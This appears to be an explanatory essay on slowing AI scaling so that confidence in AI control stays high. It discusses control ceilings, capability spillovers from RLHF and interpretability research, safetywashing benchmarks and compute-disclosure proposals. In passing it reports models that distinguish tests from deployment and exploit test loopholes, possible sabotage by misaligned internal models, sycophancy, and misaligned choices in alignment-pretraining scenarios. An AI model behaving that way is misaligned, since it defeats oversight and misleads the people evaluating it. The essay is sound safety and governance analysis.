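# Slowing AI progress to keep confidence in control high: capability spillovers from safety research and the case for scaling up very slowly

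## What it means to control an AI system with confidence

Developers release more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems every few months, and many researchers worry that people will at some point be unable to stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The experts judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously.

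One proposed response is for a developer to make its systems more capable very slowly, using the extra time to improve its safeguards and find out how capable a system those safeguards can control. But this safety research can itself make AI more capable.

The argument treats "capability", meaning how much an AI system can do, as a position on a single scale, but real systems are uneven. The experts' report found that leading systems did well on graduate-level science questions and still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses a single scale in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), thinks the reasoning still holds when there are many kinds of capability. The developer then has to avoid dangerous combinations of capability levels instead of staying below one dangerous level.

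### Control and alignment

A developer has control of an AI system when the developer's precautions would prevent a catastrophe even if the system's aims were bad. Control is different from alignment, which means that the system's aims match what the developer intends. For comparison, a bank's money is safe with an honest cashier, who does not want to steal it, but counting the tills and locking the vault may keep the money safe even if the cashier is a thief.

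Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much to establish control as a research field, defines control as ensuring that a developer's safety measures "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and try to subvert those measures (quoted in *The Case Against AI Control Research*). *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* gives two reasons a developer might want this. The developer could use models that it has not managed to align well enough to trust, including for alignment research. It would also have a second safeguard if its models turned out to be less aligned than it believed.

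Control probably works only up to some level of AI capability. A bank can guard against a dishonest cashier because its auditors understand the accounts at least as well as the cashier does. If the cashier were far cleverer than every auditor, the same precautions would give much less protection. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) states without qualification that control becomes infeasible once systems are capable enough. Less capable systems are easier to oversee on any given task and would have a harder time gaining power. Competition also makes control harder, because a developer that insists on checking every decision falls behind those that let their AI systems decide. Redwood had earlier said that developers could meet its standard without fundamental research breakthroughs, but only for the first AI systems useful enough to transform the world.

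Beyond the ceiling, a developer has to rely on alignment, which Redwood calls "deference". Under full deference, people trust AI systems with everything and would be in trouble if that trust were misplaced. Between full control and full deference, a developer might have weak control that protects against some kinds of misalignment, or might trust its systems with certain tasks while keeping control over the others. Control may therefore fail gradually, although it is convenient to talk as if it fails at a single point.

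The usefulness of AI systems below the ceiling also matters. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* includes the pessimistic argument that people could not rely on an unaligned system's answers about alignment, even if they had the system under control, because much of alignment is philosophically confusing and its results are hard to check. If this is right, a developer could keep perfect control and still make little progress on the part of the problem it most needs to solve before going further.

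### Confidence and evidence

Whether a developer is in control of an AI system depends on the system and the precautions, not on what the developer believes or what evidence it has. A developer can be confident that it is in control when it isn't. It can also be in control without being able to show it, for instance because nobody has yet tried hard to defeat its safeguards.

If a model has worked for a year without doing anything alarming, that is only weak evidence that the precautions work, because the model may never have acted against them. Tests provide better evidence, but they have become harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky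 it will be afterwards.

To control a system with confidence, a developer needs to be in control and to have evidence that justifies believing it. The developer can't be certain, so it has to choose how large a chance of losing control it will accept. Carlsmith's model likewise works with whatever probability of failure one picks as the standard. The highest controllable level is the most capable system that a developer can run while the estimated chance of losing control stays below the chosen limit. Because this chance is an estimate, two developers with identical models and safeguards can have different highest controllable levels if one has better evidence that the safeguards work. The safety margin is the distance between a system's capability and the estimated point of failure.

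Rapid AI progress makes good evidence harder to get. In 2025, a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog described an approach that puts several independent checks around a model and corrects problems by trial and error. The author conceded that this approach "largely gives up on" highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that reusing the same tests creates selection pressure that makes those tests less reliable. The author still considered it the best option available if capabilities kept advancing as fast as expected. Someone who wants the stronger kind of argument could take this as a reason to slow that progress.

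### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simple model to explain the purpose of slowing down. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. The range depends on more than control, since a developer can also extend it by improving its systems' motivations.

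*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines three abilities that decide how safely AI development goes. Safety progress is "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely". Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of AI development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development, and to hold it back when safety requires it.

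The 2025 essay illustrates them with an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation). They also need to be able to stand still until they have cleared the way ahead (capability restraint).

Slow scaling is a form of capability restraint, which would achieve little unless the developer used the extra time to raise its limit and to measure that limit well enough to go closer to it safely. As Carlsmith notes, these two kinds of work overlap, because making a system safe and understanding when it is safe draw on much of the same knowledge. If AI systems come to do most of this research, it will go much faster, but how much time they have will still matter.

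Carlsmith also wants restraint to be a standing arrangement, and warns against picturing it as a single pause after which the race resumes as before. The arrangement would apply afresh at each new level of capability and include a realistic way to earn permission for the next step. The standard for granting permission would account for the downsides of further delay, so it could not simply be proof of safety.

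### Where in a model's life a slowdown can act

Developers build a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached) in stages, and they can slow down at any stage.

The first large stage is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can postpone this run or make it smaller, but it must decide with the least evidence, because there is no model to test yet. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. METR also urges care at this stage because training is much harder to reverse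 than use. A company can stop using a model, but somebody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for as long as the company holds them.

Next comes post-training, which refines the model with curated examples and rewards for good answers. A slowdown that covered only pretraining would miss a good deal of progress, because in 2025 capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on a problem. Post-training already has natural points to pause and check the model, though, since developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A developer could lengthen the tests or require a stronger result before continuing.

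A company can then deploy the model internally, before or instead of releasing it. Internal deployment matters a great deal for the pace of progress because the model can help build its successor. Outsiders see little of it. METR points out that testing a model before release does not address staff who secretly misuse it or a misaligned model that sabotages research inside the company. A rule that temporarily bars a new model from capability research would apply at this stage.

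The last stage is release to customers or the public. Delaying release protects people from misuse, but if the company keeps using the model for its own research, capability keeps rising where outsiders can't see it. Delay also deprives developers of some evidence, since they find problems in real use that they missed beforehand.

### The argument in five premises

The case for very slow scaling comes down to five claims.

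1. For any given set of safeguards, there is a level of capability at which control fails, and nobody knows exactly where it lies.
2. Safety research can raise that level and better measurement can narrow the uncertainty about it, but both take time.
3. Some of this research also makes AI more capable. A developer that does only safety work may therefore still move towards its limit.
4. If capability rises slowly and in small steps, the developer can learn from each level before it reaches the next, and its safeguards can keep ahead.
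5. The added safety is worth what the delay costs, including benefits that arrive later and ground lost to less careful rivals.

If all five hold, a developer should keep its capability research slow enough that total progress, including spillovers from safety work, stays below the highest controllable level. "Very slowly" here means slowly relative to the speed of safety work, so it doesn't imply any particular number of years.

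The third claim can also be used to argue against doing any alignment research during a slowdown. Carlsmith observes that people might argue this if they fear the research will lead to capability breakthroughs, or think it hopeless with anything like present methods. They might instead give up on advanced AI, or wait for ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith disagrees, and treats alignment research on real AI systems as the main thing that restraint should make room for, partly because a halt lasting decades would be hard to sustain. Slow scaling makes sense only if spillovers are large enough to plan for but small enough that safety research still helps safety more than it harms it.

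### Where the argument came from

Parts of this idea appeared in separate publications. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, contains the most compact version, under the name "AI development speed limits". A company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current processes and commit to going no faster. Forethought allowed one exception, for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. METR's January 2025 advice not to build what one's safeguards cannot handle followed the same logic, and Carlsmith's model of frontier and range appeared that March.

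*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines an older view that an extra month while AI is becoming very powerful is worth more than an extra month earlier, because researchers can use it to experiment on the powerful systems themselves. Someone who accepts this view might let capabilities rise quickly now and plan to slow down later. That plan is good only if it is still possible to slow down at that point.

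AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, applies the idea to whole countries. The United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes the aim as letting both countries take the time they need to "develop confidence in the safety of their systems". The plan includes a near-total pause in AI's cognitive abilities around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, adds that the pace should change as people learn how hard alignment is.

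How much time would be enough is far from settled. Redwood Research would ideally have ample time at each phase, and would make further capability increases conditional on something like a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). It thinks this is unlikely, and plans mostly for a rush. It also tentatively guesses that if people first hand over to AI systems that are trustworthy enough, those systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of perhaps one month.

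## How safety research can advance AI capabilities

Safety researchers study the same models as capability researchers and often want the same things from them. A model that follows instructions and gets its facts right is safer in some respects and also a better product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. These gains are also called "capability spillovers".

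Capability research can also help safety. Developers adopted pretraining because it made models more accurate, and it turned out to also make them more robust. An agent that understands the world better can achieve more, but it can also foresee more of the unwanted consequences of its actions.

The best-known spillover from safety research came from a training method that alignment researchers developed and that helped turn language models into chatbots.

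### A safety method that makes models more useful

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to predict the next piece of text, so it often continued a prompt without doing what the user wanted. When researchers asked it what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options.

OpenAI's alignment team saw this as a small case of misalignment, since the model had been trained to do something other than help users. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps.

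1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 customer prompts, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

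The team called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI would at that point get more for its money from alignment work than from larger models, at least on the tasks its customers brought.

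InstructGPT's training had mixed effects on safety. The model made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text. It gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic ones. It was no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation might be that they usually obeyed the user even when this could cause harm.

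It is less clear that RLHF gave the model new abilities. GPT-3 could already answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". The team recovered most of it by mixing in some of the original kind of training. RLHF seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use.

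### Removing an obstacle to selling a model

Making a model easier to use can still speed up AI progress, because sales and investment pay for the next, more capable model. Companies also hesitate to release a model that might insult customers or embarrass the company in the press. A safety fix that prevents this may bring in a lot of money without giving the model new abilities.

Some critics think research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) advanced AI capabilities by contributing to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. That month, Paul Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

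Christiano justified the RLHF research by arguing that people find it hard to work on the deeper problems of alignment until they have tried the simple solutions. Many researchers had considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how such training might eventually fail. More ambitious proposals for supervising advanced AI also need a model that learns from an expensive overseer, and RLHF gave researchers practice in building such a model.

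He also thought the method had done little to speed up AI, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other companies would have turned to RLHF once it mattered commercially. In his view, holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and progress would have sped up more abruptly when they found out. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

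A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT's conversational design and to how easily the public could try it. He argued that people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

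Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement after comparing figures. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. He thought the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at such AI. These are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT's release as a whole, so the share due to RLHF must be smaller.

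The evidence on whether imitation could have replaced RLHF was weak. Of two OpenAI models from 2022, only the later one had RLHF. Christiano thought the gap in quality was modest, but the models may also have had different pretraining data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic judged it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone, as one outside observer guessed, this would suggest that RLHF matters most for preventing bad answers, which may barely affect an average quality score. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

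A different commenter argued that safety researchers had achieved nothing by developing RLHF if others would have done it anyway, and were to blame for the acceleration if not. Christiano answered that most scientific work matters by making things happen sooner, and that one has to compare the good and bad effects of that. This seems right, but it means he can't discount the harm as inevitable without discounting the benefit too. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without him, his work brought forward both a year of alignment research that used it and whatever money it helped to raise.

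### A scientific finding that guides better designs

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model in the hope of detecting or predicting dangerous behaviour. Knowing how a model works can also help engineers build a better one.

Most leading language models are Transformers, which have "attention heads" that let them use earlier text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a kind it calls induction heads. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalrymple" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Dalrymple" more likely to come next. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which labels every token with the one before it. The induction head finds the token labelled "Mrs", which is "Dalrymple", and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs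 the model never saw in training.

The Anthropic team suspected that this simple mechanism accounts for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. This ability has some bearing on safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to anticipate. The researchers followed 34 Transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off removed much of the ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

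Later work has supported the causal claim for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head in language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance at predicting artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

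Nine months after Anthropic's paper, a team mainly at Stanford used the idea to improve a rival to the Transformer. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by reading the text in order and keeping a running summary:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i the summary and y_i the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices the model learns. The computation needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were worse at language.

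To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested small models on two artificial tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the abilities these tasks require explain most in-context learning. In one task, which they named after induction heads, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, associative recall, it saw several pairs, such as a letter and a number, and had to supply the number paired with a given letter. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. The researchers concluded that these designs could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens that were far apart.

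They then designed a layer, H3, to do both. It combines two state space layers with multiplications that act as gates. Suppose the number 3 follows the letter *a* early in a sequence. The first layer holds the last few tokens, so it still holds the *a* when the 3 arrives. This allows a gate to pass the 3 to the second layer, which can store it for the rest of the sequence. When *a* appears again, another gate releases the 3. An induction head achieves much the same by attending to earlier tokens.

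The results on the two tasks are percentages of correct answers. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
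| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the performance gap to the Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers outperformed the Transformer and could generate text 2.4 times as fast.

Interpretability research was only partly responsible for this. The older Gated State Spaces design did almost as well as H3 once it had two attention layers, so H3's special abilities explain little of the hybrid's lead. FlashConv, which Fu and colleagues developed to train H3 faster, came from the study of computer hardware. Associative recall was already an established test and might have exposed the same weakness without Anthropic's paper, although that paper gave the team a reason to think the weakness mattered for real language.

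*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that H3 and its successor Hyena, whose paper also credits the work on induction heads, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. It still concluded that researchers should take the downsides of publishing interpretability work more seriously. H3 did have some lasting influence. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models up to the better-known Mamba, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap in language ability and describes FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later methods. The induction heads finding and the H3 design came from different organisations, which matters for slow scaling because a developer that limits its own capability research can't stop others from using what its safety teams publish.

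### A test that becomes a target

The induction-head task, which began as a description of something Transformers do, also became a specification for a new design. Meeting that specification improved performance on ordinary text.

Safety tests could also advance capabilities, since researchers can use a good test to find what a model lacks and check whether they have fixed it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend building datasets and benchmarks because a measurable goal can draw a large community to a problem. If a high score requires general ability, the community will end up improving that ability. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by being honest about what it believes, by expressing the right degree of confidence, or by knowing more. They advise safety researchers to work on the first two and leave knowledge to others.

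Developers can optimize for a test without training on its questions, by selecting training data that raises the score. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used a public collection of training text that its creators had tuned heavily on capability benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A company could select data in the same way to raise its score on a safety team's test of, say, how long a model can work without help.

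### Better oversight of AI workers

A company can hand over research to AI systems only as fast as it can check their work. If its safety team finds a more reliable way to spot mistakes or sabotage, the same number of human reviewers can oversee more delegated work, some of which may be capability research. AI control has this effect almost by design, since one of its purposes is to let developers use models they don't trust.

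Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, show on a small scale how better oversight can improve performance. They trained simulated robots with feedback from four artificial teachers, each reliable in different situations. When the program chose a teacher at random for each question, a walking robot scored an average of 259. When it always asked the teacher who knew most about the situation, the average rose to 890 with the same learning algorithm. A company could not copy this directly, because the program had information about the teachers' expertise that it would not have about real people.

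In the same paper, Daniels-Koch and Freedman hoped that better feedback would help AI do tasks whose results are hard to measure. One such task is alignment research, which they thought people might eventually automate by building on RLHF. But they acknowledged that better reward models had already improved language models and that further progress might hasten dangerous AI. They expected their work to do more good than harm, though they said they were uncertain.

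AI systems already do some of the work in safety research. For their 2026 study, Tice and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write thousands of test questions and six other models generate almost 15 million training documents. People still planned the study and chose the methods. But a team that can produce and check so much specialised data could use the same skills to teach a model mathematics or programming. These spillovers could become much larger if AI agents run whole safety projects, because a company could assign the same agents to capability research.

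### Judging research by its ratio of safety to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers should improve the balance, or loosely the ratio, between safety and general capability. They compare two new models that beat an existing model on a safety measure by the same amount. The first is otherwise no more capable than the existing model, while the second is also more capable in general. Only the first is clearly safer, because greater capability can help or harm.

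Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves its safety goal and whether it raises scores that track general capability. More cautious researchers would choose methods that have almost no effect on capability, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think there are plenty of these. Their main example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything in a model's training. Researchers have improved it without making the underlying model much more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also rather teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than about which answers users prefer, because users tend to prefer answers from a smarter model.

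The ratio of how much research advances safety to how much it advances capabilities is more informative than a label of "safety" or "capability". *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* makes this point about RLHF, which it considers both an alignment and a capability technique. On this view, the reasonable complaint about RLHF is that it improved alignment too little for the acceleration it caused.

Capability spillovers are hard to measure, however. InstructGPT at first scored worse on several public benchmarks, so a researcher who followed the recommended procedure might have concluded that RLHF had no capability spillover. RLHF's main effect was on usefulness and sales, which those benchmarks did not measure. There is also no agreed unit for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in capability, so the ratio works best when one of the two is close to zero.

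Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers don't have to build more capable systems before they can study the dangers of advanced AI, because existing systems present enough neglected problems. The rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway, and safety researchers can use the results. Christiano takes nearly the opposite view of the value of working early. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those will show the failures that matter. If he is right, avoiding every spillover would postpone some of the best research. Some companies argue that they should race ahead because their motives are good. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could count on keeping a large lead, and think the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.

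### How much spillovers matter, and the safety tax

Christiano argues that safety researchers probably contribute only a small part of total progress in AI capabilities, unless the details of a case show otherwise. This is because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

This is plausible while everyone else is racing, but it is less reassuring about slow scaling. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research causes 5% of a company's capability progress. If the company cuts progress from all other sources by 90% and keeps its safety research unchanged, total progress falls to 14.5% of its old rate, and spillovers account for about a third of what remains. Moving the idle staff into safety research would raise that share. The argument that somebody would have made the discovery anyway is also weaker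 if the main developers all slow down together.

The company can limit some spillovers more easily than others. If a safety fix increases revenue, the company can decide not to spend the money on larger training runs, but a better design is harder to ignore once the company's researchers understand it.

Others see usefulness as an advantage in a safety method, because developers will adopt it voluntarily. A method's "safety tax" or "alignment tax" is the performance it sacrifices or the trouble it adds. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a high tax might keep companies from using a method and would give them a reason to prefer unaligned models. RLHF reduced performance on some benchmarks, but customers liked the results so much that its overall tax was negative. Companies might not have deployed a method that did more for safety but made the product worse.

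This doesn't have to conflict with the ratio proposal. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves want researchers to make safety features cheaper, so a method that costs almost nothing and adds no capability would satisfy both sides, which disagree only about methods that make models better at other things.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes close to this ideal. Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training data was invented documents in which AI systems face serious temptations and behave well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The model trained without the invented documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources that the documents had not covered, the rate fell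 from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after post-training.

The treated models scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax and argue that developers are more likely to adopt methods that fit into their existing training process. By these measures, the method improved safety considerably without any capability spillover. The evidence is limited because the models were far smaller than frontier models, and choosing between two written actions is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do over a long task. The researchers also did only one training run of each kind, so some of the loss on the benchmarks may be chance.

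The method also worked late in training. When the documents were added only in about the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on a model it already has, without first training a more capable one.

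## Telling safety research from capability research

A developer that slows its capability research but continues its safety research has to decide which projects count as safety. If a rule binds several companies, outsiders must be able to check these decisions, because each company has a reason to label its most valuable work as safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power ("compute") among capability research, safety research and customers. One simple rule Gan tested was to fix the share of compute for safety research before anyone knew how well that research would work. This rule had little downside unless the safety research also advanced capability.

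### What safety benchmarks measure

One way to tell safety research from capability research is to measure whether models score better on a safety benchmark whenever they become more capable. If they do, a higher score is poor evidence of separate progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of passing off capability gains as safety gains, examined how common this is.

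1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This single combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. A model's value on it is its capability score.
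3. They compared the models' order by capability score with their order on each safety benchmark, counting a higher result as safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

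| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on overseeing advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Graduate-level science, also used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
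| The same, judged by public votes | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Coping with typos and paraphrases | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

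Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. On some others, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

The name of a research area was a poor guide. Researchers file both AdvGLUE and jailbreak tests under "adversarial robustness", but capable models did better on the first and slightly worse on the second. Even two ways of scoring the same property could disagree. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

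Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence, p is how often it is right at that confidence, and E means the average. Only the first term measures calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% confident scores 0.24, while one that is always 95% confident scores 0.0475 because it is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

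These figures help sort benchmarks, but they are less useful for sorting research projects. TruthfulQA's high correlation means that capable models do well on it, but a method might raise the score without making a model more capable. A researcher could test this by applying the method to a fixed model and measuring its effect on both the score and general capabilities. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think researchers stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. They give an example from image recognition, where later researchers drifted back to measures that rewarded capability. They also left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which had no well-established benchmarks.

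The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods changed, but no comparable survey of newer models seems to have appeared. Some researchers have measured individual methods, as Tice and colleagues did when they added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data. Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety research as a whole contributes to capabilities. A forecast in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) simply assumes that a company spending 25% of its compute on safety research and 5% on capability research would get as much capability progress from the safety research as from another 5% spent on capability research. Half of the company's effective capability effort would then come from safety work.

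### Sorting a company's computing jobs

Nobody can measure most spillovers in advance, so recent proposals sort work by type of activity. The most detailed is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and then shift some of it away from capability research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any rule for slowing AI needs such records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips.

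Dean and Larsen's proposal has three steps before an outside auditor gets involved.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, how many chip-hours it used and who started it. For a research job, it also records the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any agents or further jobs that the job started. When staff use a model internally, the company records which research jobs the model launched and whether its output goes into training. Serving customers and monitoring have their own entries.
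2. **Classification.** The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, and a mixture of AI systems and people sorts the jobs into capability and non-capability work. It estimates separately how much compute sat idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capability projects. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.

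Capability compute means compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also benefits safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that isn't slowing down, capability research takes 64% of compute, and serving customers whose conversations later feed into training takes another 2%, for a capability total of 66%. Other research takes 4%.

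The definition is less strict than the word "any" implies. Elsewhere, Dean and Larsen describe non-capability research as having "minimal" capability effects, and internal safety work as having no "significant" ones. If "any" effect counted, very little safety research would be exempt. They acknowledge many edge cases and say the exact boundary matters little if companies can't use the exempt category for work with large spillovers. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they add that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

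In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reframe their work to escape it. Experts should be able to agree on how it applies to a project, even when they disagree about how much the project helps capabilities. The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and people outside the companies still get access to AI. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt useful capability work. They would consider dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if these proved too hard to judge.

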